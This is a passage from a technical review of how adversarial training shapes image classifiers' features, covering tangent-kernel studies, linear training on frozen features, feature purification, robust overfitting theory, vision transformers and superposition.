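$$S(K_1,K_2)=1-\frac{\sum_{ij}K_1(x_i,x_j)\,K_2(x_i,x_j)}{\|K_1\|\,\|K_2\|},$$

where $\|K\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose there are only two images. In the first kernel, training on one image has no effect on the other, so the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the second kernel, training on either image affects both equally, so every entry is one. The distance between them is $1-2/(\sqrt2\times2)\approx0.29$.

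Multiplying a kernel by a constant does not change this distance, so the distance measures changes in the pattern of similarities but not in their overall size. It also covers only the sampled images. Two networks can have identical kernels on 500 images and still respond very differently to small perturbations of those images, so a small kernel distance does not imply similar robustness.

In adversarial training, the images change along with the weights. Tsilivis and Kempe computed the kernel on the attacked images, so some of the kernel change they measured may come from the perturbations rather than the weights.

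### What the initial kernel predicts

Tsilivis and Kempe first tested whether they could find a network's weaknesses from its initial kernel, before training begins. If an infinitely wide network starts with zero output and undergoes ordinary training with the squared loss, its score $f_t(x)$ has a closed formula that depends only on the architecture, the training data and the training time $t$. With two classes, an attacker can therefore compute the FGSM perturbation $-y\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xf_t(x))$ without knowing the network's weights.

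They tried this attack on networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 units, trained at a low learning rate to keep them close to the lazy regime. The tasks were MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, and telling cars from planes in CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. The kernel's gradients closely matched the networks' gradients throughout training. Attacks computed from the kernel reduced accuracy about as much as those computed from the networks, eventually to 0%.

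These attacks do not work on networks that leave the lazy regime. Loo and colleagues found that PGD perturbations computed for a linear model trained on the initial kernel of a ResNet-18 had no effect on fully trained ResNet-18s. They infer that theories based on the initial kernel may not describe adversarial examples in practical networks. But the linear model was only 34% accurate on unperturbed images, so the attacks may also have failed because the model had learned so little.

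The initial kernel also gives some insight into which parts of a prediction are fragile. Let $\mathbf K$ again be the table of kernel values between training images, and $k(x)$ the row of values between $x$ and those images. If $\mathbf K$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$, the fully trained prediction for labels $\mathbf y$ is a sum of components

$$f^{(i)}(x)=\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\big(k(x)\cdot v_i\big)\,\big(v_i\cdot\mathbf y\big).$$

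Tsilivis and Kempe treated each component as a classifier and measured its accuracy on new images, with and without an FGSM attack on that component. The components with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many others predicted the label better than chance but failed under attack.

Training fits the robust components first because they have larger eigenvalues. By time $t$ it has fitted a share $1-e^{-\lambda_it}$ of component $i$, where $\lambda_i$ is that component's eigenvalue. At $t=5$ that is 99% of a component with eigenvalue 1 and only 5% of one with eigenvalue 0.01. Later gains in accuracy therefore come from components that are easier to attack, which may be one reason early stopping helps a fixed kernel.

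Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the initial kernel's components by robustness and built new kernels from the most robust ones. For cars and planes, an intermediate number of components gave some robustness. For the ten MNIST digits, no number gave a classifier that was both reasonably accurate and robust. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) reports that kernel regression with the complete kernel had 98.46% standard accuracy on MNIST but only 0.07% robust accuracy. At least in these experiments, a robust network needed something beyond the initial kernel's robust components.

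### How adversarial training changes the kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernel of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 over 200 epochs of ordinary training and of adversarial training with 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. In both cases the pattern of similarities changed quickly at first and then slowed. Under adversarial training it changed more in total but settled earlier, after a few epochs. The kernel's entries also kept growing under ordinary training, until the kernel was orders of magnitude larger than the adversarially trained one.

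Adversarial training also concentrated more of the kernel in its 20 largest eigenvalues. Tsilivis and Kempe interpret this as a greater reliance on robust components. Their interpretation assumes that the largest components of the learned kernel are robust, as those of the initial kernel are.

Loo and colleagues found a similar pattern in ResNet-18s trained for 100 epochs. The kernel was close to its final form within 30 epochs under both ordinary training and adversarial training with a budget of 4/255, but the two final kernels were different. In a third set of runs, they used ordinary training for 50 epochs and then switched to adversarial training. The kernel changed again after the switch, but much less than at the start of training. Ordinary training had apparently already made many of the changes needed for adversarial training.

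They also visualised the kernels by searching for images whose features best matched each of the top four eigenvectors. The images for the initial kernel looked like noise, and those for the ordinarily trained kernel contained some edges but were mostly uninterpretable. The images for the adversarially trained kernel clearly resembled particular classes. However, adversarial training left each class's kernel less specialised for its own labels than ordinary training did, which suggests that adversarially trained networks share more features between classes. This fits the earlier observation that networks lose shared features when catastrophic overfitting destroys their robustness.

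Longer training complicates the idea that features settle early. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained ResNet-18s for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The kernel went through three stages:

1. It changed quickly for about ten epochs.
2. It changed very little from one epoch to the next until epoch 100.
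3. It changed sharply again after the first cut in the learning rate.

The same stages appeared under ordinary, FGSM and PGD training, and under a variant of PGD training that avoids robust overfitting. Even the middle stage may involve more change than it seems to, because small changes in a consistent direction can add up over 90 epochs.

The two ResNet-18 studies disagree about when adversarial training starts to affect the kernel. Loo and colleagues found distinct kernels early in training. Li and colleagues found that the kernels of all the training methods were nearly the same during the middle stage and diverged only after the learning rate fell. The reason is unclear.

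Li and colleagues used the similarity to save computation. On their hardware, an epoch of PGD training took 90 seconds and an ordinary epoch took 25. Training normally for 140 epochs and then adversarially for 60 took 49% as long as 200 epochs of PGD training, and they report no loss of robustness under 20-step PGD. Features learned without attacks are therefore a good starting point for adversarial training, at least when the features can still change afterwards.

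### Adversarial training on frozen features

Loo and colleagues tested what happens when the features cannot change. In the first stage, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 100 epochs, either normally or adversarially, and reached weights $\theta_1$. In the second stage, they trained the linear model

$$g(x)=\nabla_\theta f(\theta_1,x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_1)$$

for another 100 epochs. This is the linearised network without the first network's own output. It starts at zero everywhere, so the first stage can affect its predictions only through the features $\nabla_\theta f(\theta_1,x)$.

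The network's batch normalisation uses running averages of each layer's mean and spread. Updating these would change the features, so Loo and colleagues froze the averages after the first stage.

The table gives mean results over three runs, with PGD attacks at a budget of 4/255. The learned features come from 100 epochs of first-stage training.

| Source of the features | Ordinary linear training: standard accuracy | Ordinary linear training: accuracy under PGD | Adversarial linear training: standard accuracy | Adversarial linear training: accuracy under PGD |
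|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights | 34.11% | 0.00% | 10.46% | 6.27% |
| Ordinary training | 85.06% | 41.41% | 84.85% | 76.15% |
| Adversarial training | 79.65% | 55.46% | 81.23% | 57.50% |

For comparison, adversarial training of the whole network gave 81.58% standard accuracy and 51.77% accuracy under PGD.

The initial features did very badly, as expected from Wang and colleagues' theorem that lazily trained networks remain vulnerable to a single gradient step. But the first row probably understates what these features can do. A classifier that always gives the same answer would score 10% on both measures, so adversarial training did not even find the best constant prediction. Fu and Wang's infinitely wide convolutional kernel reached 27% under PGD at twice the budget.

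Features from adversarial training gave a robust classifier even though the second stage used only unperturbed images. Stopping the first stage after ten epochs worked even better, giving 62.09% accuracy under PGD. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proved that robustness can carry over in this way in a network with one hidden layer. In the paper's model, adversarial training makes almost every hidden unit respond to only one underlying feature of the data. If every unit does so, ordinary training on a new task is enough for good robustness.

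Their theory doesn't predict the result in the middle row, because ordinary training in their model can leave the hidden units vulnerable. The network that supplied those features had essentially no accuracy under PGD, but a linear model trained on the same features without attacks had 41% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 9.75 points between runs. Loo and colleagues suggest that the network fits most of the data early, while its kernel is still fragile, and keeps those early contributions in its output. The linear model starts from zero and uses only the later features.

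They offer two guesses about why adversarial training then raises the figure to 76%. The network may benefit from learning the overall structure of the task before fitting the finer details. Training may also be more stable when the features stay fixed while the model adapts to attacks. They say they have no clear explanation, and neither guess accounts for why features from ordinary training did so much better than those from adversarial training.

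At a budget of 8/255, ordinary linear training on the adversarially trained features reached 49.15% accuracy under PGD, compared with 32.29% on the ordinary features. Adversarial training of the whole network reached 35.80%. Loo and colleagues report that adversarial training on frozen learned features keeps its advantage at this budget.

However, Loo and colleagues did not tune their training settings, and their comparison networks were weak. With early stopping, Rice and colleagues reached 53% under PGD at 8/255, well above 35.80% and above even the 51.77% that Loo and colleagues reached at half that budget. Some of the apparent advantage of linear training may therefore come from an unusually weak baseline.

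### Does PGD overestimate the 76%?

All these robustness figures come from PGD, which can fail when a model's gradients are uninformative, a problem called gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) studies networks that resist gradient attacks for this reason. It also notes that AutoAttack, the usual stronger test, is known to have overestimated the robustness of several models. Loo and colleagues themselves note that PGD was designed for ordinary networks and is unproven against linearised ones.

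In a linearised ReLU network, changing a unit's hidden weights $w$ by $c$ adds the term $a\,(c\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)$ to the output, where $a$ is the unit's output weight. This term can jump when the unit switches on, and the gradient does not indicate the jump in advance.

Suppose $w=(1,0)$, $c=(0,-1)$, $a=1$ and $x=(-0.01,\,1)$. The unit is off, so this term and its gradient are both zero. Increasing the first coordinate by 0.02 switches the unit on and lowers the output by 1, but this term's zero gradient does not direct PGD toward that move. An ordinary ReLU network has no such jumps, because each unit's output is zero where it switches.

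A ResNet-18 has very many such units, and PGD may miss their combined effect. Two of Loo and colleagues' results are consistent with this. First, perturbations computed for the linear models were much less effective against fully trained networks than perturbations computed for ordinary networks. Weak attacks would produce that result, but a linear model that relies on different features would too.

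For the second result, Loo and colleagues tested whether the features need to stay frozen. They started from a network after ten epochs of adversarial training and continued training on unperturbed images, using either the linear model or the whole network at a low learning rate. In both cases they subtracted the starting network's output.

| Second-stage model | Batch-normalisation averages | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, budget 4/255 | Kernel distance from the start |
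|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Frozen | 81.73% | 62.09% | 0 |
| Whole network | Frozen | 82.11% | 44.99% | 0.0140 |
| Linear | Updated | 30.80% | 19.45% | 0.0012 |
| Whole network | Updated | 52.46% | 20.91% | 0.0228 |

With frozen averages, the two models had nearly the same standard accuracy and kernel, but the linear model was 17 points more accurate under PGD. Loo and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on keeping the features fixed. Gradient masking in the linear model would also produce this difference.

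Updating the averages ruined both models. Loo and colleagues attribute this to the change in the kernel, but the results do not fit that explanation well. The linear model with updated averages lost 51 points of standard accuracy at a kernel distance of only 0.0012, while the whole network with frozen averages lost none at a distance of 0.0140. Batch normalisation must affect accuracy in some way that kernel distance does not measure. Li and colleagues also found that replacing the running averages with those of the current batch barely affected standard accuracy but substantially lowered robust accuracy on test images.

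This test used features from ten epochs of adversarial training. The 76% model also used frozen averages, but its features came from ordinary training, so we can't tell from the test how sensitive that model would be.

Gradient masking cannot easily explain the whole difference. All the linear models contain jumps, including the one on adversarially trained features, which reached only 57.50%, so masking would have to be much stronger for features from ordinary training. An attack that uses only the model's outputs, or one that transfers perturbations from other networks, would help settle the question. No published work seems to have evaluated the 76% model with stronger attacks, so the figure is best treated as an upper bound. The difference in standard accuracy between initial and learned features is much more certain because it does not depend on any attack.

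### Linear theory after the features settle

Loo and colleagues propose linear training on learned features as a middle ground between theory and practice, but only some of the linear results apply to it directly.

The convergence argument of Gao and colleagues is simpler when the features are frozen, because a convex loss is then exactly convex in the weights at any width. With enough small steps, the average training loss under the training attack is therefore at most slightly above the lowest worst-case loss the features allow. Good features lower that minimum, which may be why the same second-stage training worked so much better on learned features than on initial ones.

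Other linear results do not carry over so easily. The dual-norm formula does not apply, because learned features are still curved in the input.

The sample-size bounds have a different problem. They assume that the features do not depend on the training examples, but Loo and colleagues learned the features and fitted the linear model on the same data set. In the extreme case, a feature could store the label of every training image, and a linear model could then fit the training set perfectly without learning anything about new images. Learning the features on half the images and fitting the linear model on the other half would avoid this, but each stage would have less data.

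Linear training on learned features also poorly describes ordinary adversarial training. Tsilivis and Kempe linearised a CIFAR-10 network after 25 or 50 epochs of adversarial training and continued the attacks on the linear model. Training did not collapse, but it seemed to stagnate compared with training the whole network. The earlier they linearised, the larger the gap between standard and robust accuracy. The kernel in this experiment had settled by their measure, so a nearly constant kernel does not guarantee that the remaining training is linear.

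On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting begins soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which is also when Li and colleagues saw the kernel start to change again. A linear theory that begins when the features first settle would therefore miss the changes that accompany robust overfitting.

Linear training may still be useful as a practical method. *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal* (2023) applies it outside adversarial training, by linearising a pre-trained transformer and penalising the squared distance its weights move. With the squared loss, this is ridge regression on learned features. Loo and colleagues estimate that linear training takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, but much less than PGD training. If the first stage supplies robust features, the second can use unperturbed images and avoid most of the computation that adversarial training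 needs.

The proposal's main omission is that it doesn't explain where the features come from. Adversarial linear training gave 6%, 57% or 76% accuracy under PGD depending only on how the first stage had shaped the features, and a theory of the second stage alone can't explain that difference. The robustness theory is incomplete even for kernels trained without attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) describes the robustness of ordinarily trained, overfitted kernel models as largely unexplored.

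LeJeune and Alemohammad (2023) extend the linear model by letting its features change in a limited way. In *An Adaptive Tangent Feature Perspective of Neural Networks*, training can apply a linear transformation to the gradient features while fitting their weights. They show that this is equivalent to fitting the original features with a penalty that favours approximately low-rank solutions, so training concentrates on a few combinations of features. The model describes how a kernel can adapt to its labels, but it does not include an attacker. Explaining why adversarial training produces robust features requires a theory in which the attack affects how the features change.

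## Theories in which adversarial training learns features

Several theories published since 2020 describe how adversarial training changes a network's features, though only for small networks on synthetic data. Their clearest success is showing that, on one classification task, an adversarially trained network becomes robust but no model built on the initial kernel can.

### Feature purification

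Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proposed that ordinary training leaves small impurities in a network's hidden weights, and that adversarial training makes the network robust by removing them. In their data model, every input is a sparse combination of hidden patterns:

$$x=\sum_{j=1}^{d}z_jM_j+\text{noise},\qquad y=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d}w^*_jz_j\Big).$$

The patterns $M_j$ are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. In any input, only about $k$ of the $d$ amounts $z_j$ are nonzero, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$. Similarly, a photograph contains only a few of all possible shapes and textures. Every pattern affects the label, and the weights $w^*_j$ are similar in size.

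The proof follows a ReLU network with one hidden layer through three stages.

1. At the random initial weights, each unit overlaps slightly with every pattern. Some units happen to overlap more with one pattern than with the others, and training amplifies this lead until that pattern dominates.
2. Ordinary training also adds a tiny amount of every other pattern to each unit, because every pattern carries some information about the label. Allen-Zhu and Li call these additions dense mixtures.
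3. Adversarial training, starting from these weights, shrinks the mixtures but keeps each unit's main pattern.

A simplified example shows why the mixtures matter. Suppose there are 10,000 patterns, and each input contains 100 of them with values of $+0.1$ or $-0.1$. The label is the sign of the sum of these values, which typically has a magnitude of about 1. The network has one unit per pattern. Each unit outputs its weighted sum if the magnitude of that sum exceeds 0.05, and zero otherwise. The score is the sum of the outputs. In the second row below, each unit's weights also include 0.005 of every other pattern. The attacker has a Euclidean budget of 0.02, which is 2% of the input's length.

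| Classifier | Typical size of the score | Largest change the attacker can make |
|---|---|---|
| One pattern per unit | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| One pattern per unit, plus dense mixtures | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| Linear classifier that adds up all the patterns | 1.0 | 2.00 |

The mixtures raise the score on unperturbed inputs by half, so ordinary training favours them. But they let the attacker change the score through the 9,900 patterns that are absent from the input. They act like the many weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, except that here training creates the weakness inside the network. Since the mixtures depend on the labelling rule, not the random initial weights, the same perturbation should also work against separately trained networks.

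Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary training gives high standard accuracy on this kind of data but leaves the network vulnerable to perturbations of a certain small length. Further adversarial training makes the network robust to every perturbation of that length, even if the training attack takes only one gradient step. This guarantee is stronger than that of Gao and colleagues, whose theorem covers only the attack used in training.

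### A lower bound for the initial kernel

The linear classifier in the example classifies every unperturbed input correctly, but is the easiest to attack because it responds to all 10,000 patterns. A robust classifier has to detect which patterns are present and ignore the rest. The units of a random network cannot do this, because each one switches on or off according to a random combination of all the patterns.

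Allen-Zhu and Li proved that linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and the network's own initial tangent kernel cannot withstand perturbations as large as those the adversarially trained network resists. The result holds however these models are trained. For the tangent kernel, it assumes that the number of hidden units grows at most polynomially with the number of coordinates $d$. Gao and colleagues' proof that a robust network exists near the initial weights requires a width exponential in $d$, so the two results don't contradict each other.

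The earlier result on the fragility of lazy training assumes a limit on how far the weights move. The purification bound doesn't require this assumption because it covers every linear model on the initial features, but it applies only to this sparse data.

The bound also does not cover learned kernels. In the example, ordinary training already gives units that switch on for the right patterns. A linear model on those frozen switches could give each unit new weights containing only its main pattern, and so become as robust as the network in the first row. This may partly explain why Loo and colleagues got such high accuracy under PGD from adversarial linear training on ordinarily learned features. Their models also started from zero, without the first network's output and any mixtures it contained. Neither study tests this explanation.

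Allen-Zhu and Li looked for purification in real networks by training AlexNet and ResNet-34, two convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10. When they continued with adversarial training, individual units kept much of their earlier direction, while the patterns they responded to became visibly cleaner. Loo and colleagues' kernel images also became clearer under adversarial training. These observations support the account but don't establish that dense mixtures cause the vulnerability. Nobody knows the true hidden patterns of photographs, so researchers can't separate a unit's mixture from its main pattern as the proof does.

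The theorem also assumes enough training examples for the network to learn the patterns rather than memorise the examples, so it does little to explain robust overfitting.

### Learning part of the signal, then memorising noise

*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) studies how an adversarially trained network can have high standard accuracy but a large gap between its robust accuracy on training data and on test data. Each input consists of several patches. One patch contains the signal $\alpha y v$, where $y$ is the label, $v$ is a unit vector, and $\alpha$ is the signal's strength. The other patches contain Gaussian noise perpendicular to $v$.

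Their network applies the same hidden units to every patch and raises each response to an odd power $q$, such as 3. Its margin on an unperturbed example is

$$\tfrac12\big(\alpha^qU+V\big),\qquad U=\sum_r(w_r\cdot v)^q,$$

where $V$ is the part that comes from the noise patches. $U$ measures how well the network has learned the signal. On a training example, a large $V$ means that the network recognises that example's particular noise.

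In training, the attacker can change only the signal patch, and only along $v$. The budget $\epsilon$ is slightly below $\alpha$, so the attack replaces $\alpha$ with the much smaller $\alpha-\epsilon$. With $\alpha=10$, $\epsilon=9.9$ and $q=3$, the signal's contribution to the margin falls to a millionth of its original value. Li and Li proved that training then goes through three phases:

1. The network learns the signal until it classifies unperturbed examples well.
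2. Signal learning nearly stops, because the remaining loss comes mostly from attacked examples, in which almost no signal is left.
3. The network memorises the noise in each training example, which lets it classify the attacked version correctly.

The model learns the signal first because the signal appears in every example, whereas each noise pattern appears in only one. For $q=3$, memorising the noise takes about $N(\alpha/s)^3$ times as long as learning the signal, where $N$ is the number of examples, $\alpha$ is the length of the signal and $s$ is the typical length of a noise patch. With 20 examples and equal lengths, that is about 20 times as long.

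At the end of training, standard test error and robust training error are close to zero, but robust test error is at least about 50%. The network has memorised the noise in its training inputs, which does not help on new inputs because their noise is different. Yet a linear classifier that projects every patch onto $v$ and sums the results would resist the training attack perfectly, because the attack never reverses the signal and the noise is perpendicular to $v$.

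Clarysse and colleagues' linear result on directed attacks has a similar cause, but Li and Li's network adds a sequence of phases and a power $q$ that makes the weakened signal much harder to learn.

Li and Li's assumptions favour this outcome. The training loss must include some unperturbed examples, so the theory does not cover adversarial training in its strict min-max form. The attack is also assumed to remove nearly all of the signal, whereas a perturbation of 8/255 leaves a photograph recognisable. Because the signal contributes almost nothing under attack in any phase of training, the theory explains a gap between robust training and test accuracy, but not the rise and fall of robust test accuracy that Rice and colleagues measured.

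A simulation with 20 training examples followed the predicted phases. It ended with 98.5% standard test accuracy and 17.5% test accuracy under PGD, while both accuracies were 100% on the training set. But the attack budget and the signal strength were both 10, so the attacker could erase the signal completely. No classifier can have more than 50% robust accuracy in that setting, so the 17.5% result is weak evidence of what adversarial training does when a robust solution exists.

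Li and Li also compared the network size needed for robustness near the training examples with the size needed for robustness on new inputs. They took an accurate but fragile network and changed its output only near the training examples, where the new network returns the stored label. For $N$ examples with $D$ coordinates, this takes about $ND$ extra parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. A network that is robust on new inputs can need a number of parameters exponential in $D$, but only for the worst data distributions, which may not include photographs.

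On CIFAR-10, with PGD training at a budget of 8/255, widening a WideResNet-34 to ten times its basic width raised robust training accuracy from 64.19% to 99.57%. Larger networks can fit attacked examples better, as the theory predicts. But at the largest sizes the gap between robust training and test accuracy began to shrink, which the memorisation argument does not explain.

In a companion paper, *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li assumed that each input has strong robust features and weaker but more numerous non-robust ones. Ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust features, while adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones. The two papers reach opposite conclusions about adversarial training because they make different assumptions about the data. Lee and Chung extended the approach to adversarial distillation, in which a student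 network learns from a robust teacher's outputs. They used it to explain why some highly robust teachers fail to make their students more robust.

### Three perturbation ranges for vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention, learned weights that determine how much each patch draws on the others. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified version with one attention layer and a fixed linear output in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*. As in Li and Li's model, one patch carries the signal and the others contain Gaussian noise perpendicular to it. The two classes have perpendicular signals of the same length $\|\mu\|$, and the attacker can move every patch a Euclidean distance of up to $\epsilon$.

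The results depend on the signal-to-noise ratio

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma\sqrt d},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise's standard deviation and $d$ is the number of coordinates in a patch. With $N$ training examples, $M$ patches, an attention layer of hidden dimension $h$ and a target training loss of $\beta$, there are three ranges of budget:

| Budget per patch | Effect on attention | Condition on the data | Result |
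|---|---|---|---|
| Up to order $\|\mu\|/\log h$ | Learns to favour the signal patch, much as in ordinary training | $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ at least a constant | Low robust error on new inputs |
| Above that, up to order $\|\mu\|$ | Stays almost uniform, so the transformer acts as a linear model | $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ at least of order $1/\beta$ | Low robust error, but training takes about $M$ times as long |
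| $\|\mu\|$ or more | Not applicable | None | Robust error of at least 25% for every classifier |

In the first two ranges, the network fits the attacked training examples and has a robust test error of at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\,(1-\epsilon/\|\mu\|)^2\Big)$$

for some constant $C$. Fitting the training set is therefore harmless in this model if enough of the signal survives the attack. Li and Li's network overfits badly even though its signal is stronger than the noise, largely because the attack removes almost all of it.

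The middle range matters most for the linear theory, because a nonlinear network trained there ends up behaving like a linear one. The attack cancels the updates that would make attention separate signal from noise. The network then averages all patches, so the linear analysis of the worst perturbation applies.

That analysis also shows how much the hidden constants matter. The two signals are $\sqrt2\,\|\mu\|$ apart, so an attacker with a budget of $0.71\|\mu\|$ can move both to their midpoint, where no classifier can do better than chance. A linear model that averages $M$ patches is less robust, because the attacker can perturb every patch while only one contains signal. It can resist a budget of at most $0.71\|\mu\|/M$, or $0.044\|\mu\|$ for the 16 patches in the synthetic experiments. If the constants were 1, the middle range would begin at about $0.21\|\mu\|$ for the hidden dimension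 $h=128$ used in those experiments, well above the averaging model's limit. The range would include budgets that this model can resist only if $h$ exceeded about 7 billion.

Zhang and colleagues tested the data condition by varying the number of synthetic training examples, $N$, from 2 to 22 and the SNR from 0.16 to 16. Under attacks of $0.05\|\mu\|$, a boundary of the predicted form, $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2=\text{constant}$, separated high from low test accuracy. Halving the SNR thus requires about four times as many examples.

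Similar patterns appeared on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with small transformers and with the standard ViT-Base. Each image was rescaled to a fixed length, and Gaussian noise was added to control the SNR. Almost any classifier does better with more data and less noise, so the shape of the boundary is better evidence for the theory than the improvement. The theory can't yet predict whether a network will overfit on ordinary photographs, because they don't come divided into signal and noise with a known ratio.

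### What the proofs gave up and what they kept

All three analyses work without the convex outer problem that made linear adversarial training tractable. They track how fast the weights grow along a few important directions instead of solving for the final weights. This tracking requires data in which those directions are known in advance.

| Theory | Trained part of the network | Data | Training attack |
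|---|---|---|---|
| Feature purification | One hidden ReLU layer | Sparse sums of perpendicular patterns | Can be a single gradient step |
| Li and Li | One hidden convolutional layer with a power activation | One signal patch and perpendicular noise | Exact worst case along the signal |
| Zhang and colleagues | One attention layer | One signal patch and perpendicular noise | Exact worst case in every patch |

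In each case the output weights stay fixed, so training cannot change how the layers divide the computation, and none of these theories describes how features build on one another in a deep network. The results are also less precise than those for linear models, whose exact error formulas agree with simulations at moderate sizes. These theorems mostly give orders of magnitude for very large dimensions. They can predict which features grow and in what order, but not the robust accuracy of a ResNet against perturbations of size 8/255.

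### Superposition

Interpretability research, which studies what a network's internal quantities represent, offers another account of how attacks and features interact. Networks seem to represent more features than they have units by giving the features overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. The overlaps cause little interference when few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many features together so that their small effects on one target feature add up.

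Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b).$$

Before the ReLU, each reconstructed feature is a linear function of the input, so the dual-norm calculation again gives the worst perturbation of a single feature. Suppose all 100 features have directions of length 1, spread as evenly as possible through the 20 dimensions. Their typical overlap is about 0.2, and an attacker can shift a reconstructed feature, before the ReLU, by up to $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ times the Euclidean length of the perturbation. If the directions were perpendicular, the largest shift would equal that length.

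In the toy model, superposition and adversarial vulnerability affect each other. Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by changing how often features were active. More superposition went with greater vulnerability, except for a dip where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average interference between features was about twice as high in the non-robust models they compared as in the robust ones. They offer an intuition based on average and worst-case interference, but describe it as a conceptual framework, not a formal result.

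Gorton and Lewis's evidence from practical networks is less direct. Nobody knows a ResNet-18's true features, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a network's internal activity from a few active features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained ImageNet networks more accurately than that of an ordinary one, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But a robust network's activity may be easier to reconstruct because it varies along fewer directions. This is plausible because Tsilivis and Kempe found that adversarial training concentrates the kernel in its largest eigenvalues.

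In the last block of a ResNet-18, PGD attacks raised the average number of active autoencoder features from 126 to 351, while FGSM attacks raised it only to 128. The PGD result fits the interference account, but an attack may also activate many features as a by-product of changing the network's prediction in some other way.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same toy model to test which features adversarial training discards. Of the 100 features, 30 had a maximum value of 6 and 70 had a maximum of 0.2. Adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all of them in the two sparsest settings.

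The choice of strengths makes this outcome easy to obtain. When features are active 12% of the time, the attack has a length of about 1, five times the largest value a weak feature can take. The weak features contribute only about 0.3% of the input's average squared length, so a model loses little by dropping them. Adversarial training of linear classifiers also drops coordinates whose signal is smaller than the attack budget. Elimadi notes that the explanation is conceptual and still needs testing on real networks.

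*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested the broader claim that adversarial training always reduces superposition, using PGD training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks ranged from a single hidden layer to a ResNet-18. Adversarial training tended to reduce the number of features in low-capacity networks, but the effect shifted towards an increase as capacity grew. A large network may add robust features without giving up as many others. Adversarial training therefore doesn't always reduce superposition, at least when features are counted using autoencoders.

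*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) likewise concludes from toy models and vision transformers that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but has not been shown to be necessary. It suggests that superposition may matter most when capacity is limited, and that attacks otherwise exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation.

Some adversarial examples do not seem to involve meaningful features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, compared each attacked network with four others of the same design trained from different random weights. If a perturbation hardly affects the other networks, it probably exploits a quirk of one network rather than a feature that helps predict the label. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, many successful small-budget attacks on ordinary networks were of this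 kind, while larger attacks mostly changed predictive features.

Adversarial training protected networks from both kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10, PGD needed a perturbation budget of about 32/255 to substantially change an adversarially trained network's predictive features. Theories that describe only which features a network keeps therefore leave out part of what adversarial training does.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated an experiment meant to supply robust features through the data alone. They altered training images to match the internal features of an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on them without attacks. At a budget of 8/255, the new network's robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The altered images still contained non-robust features, which the new network could learn.
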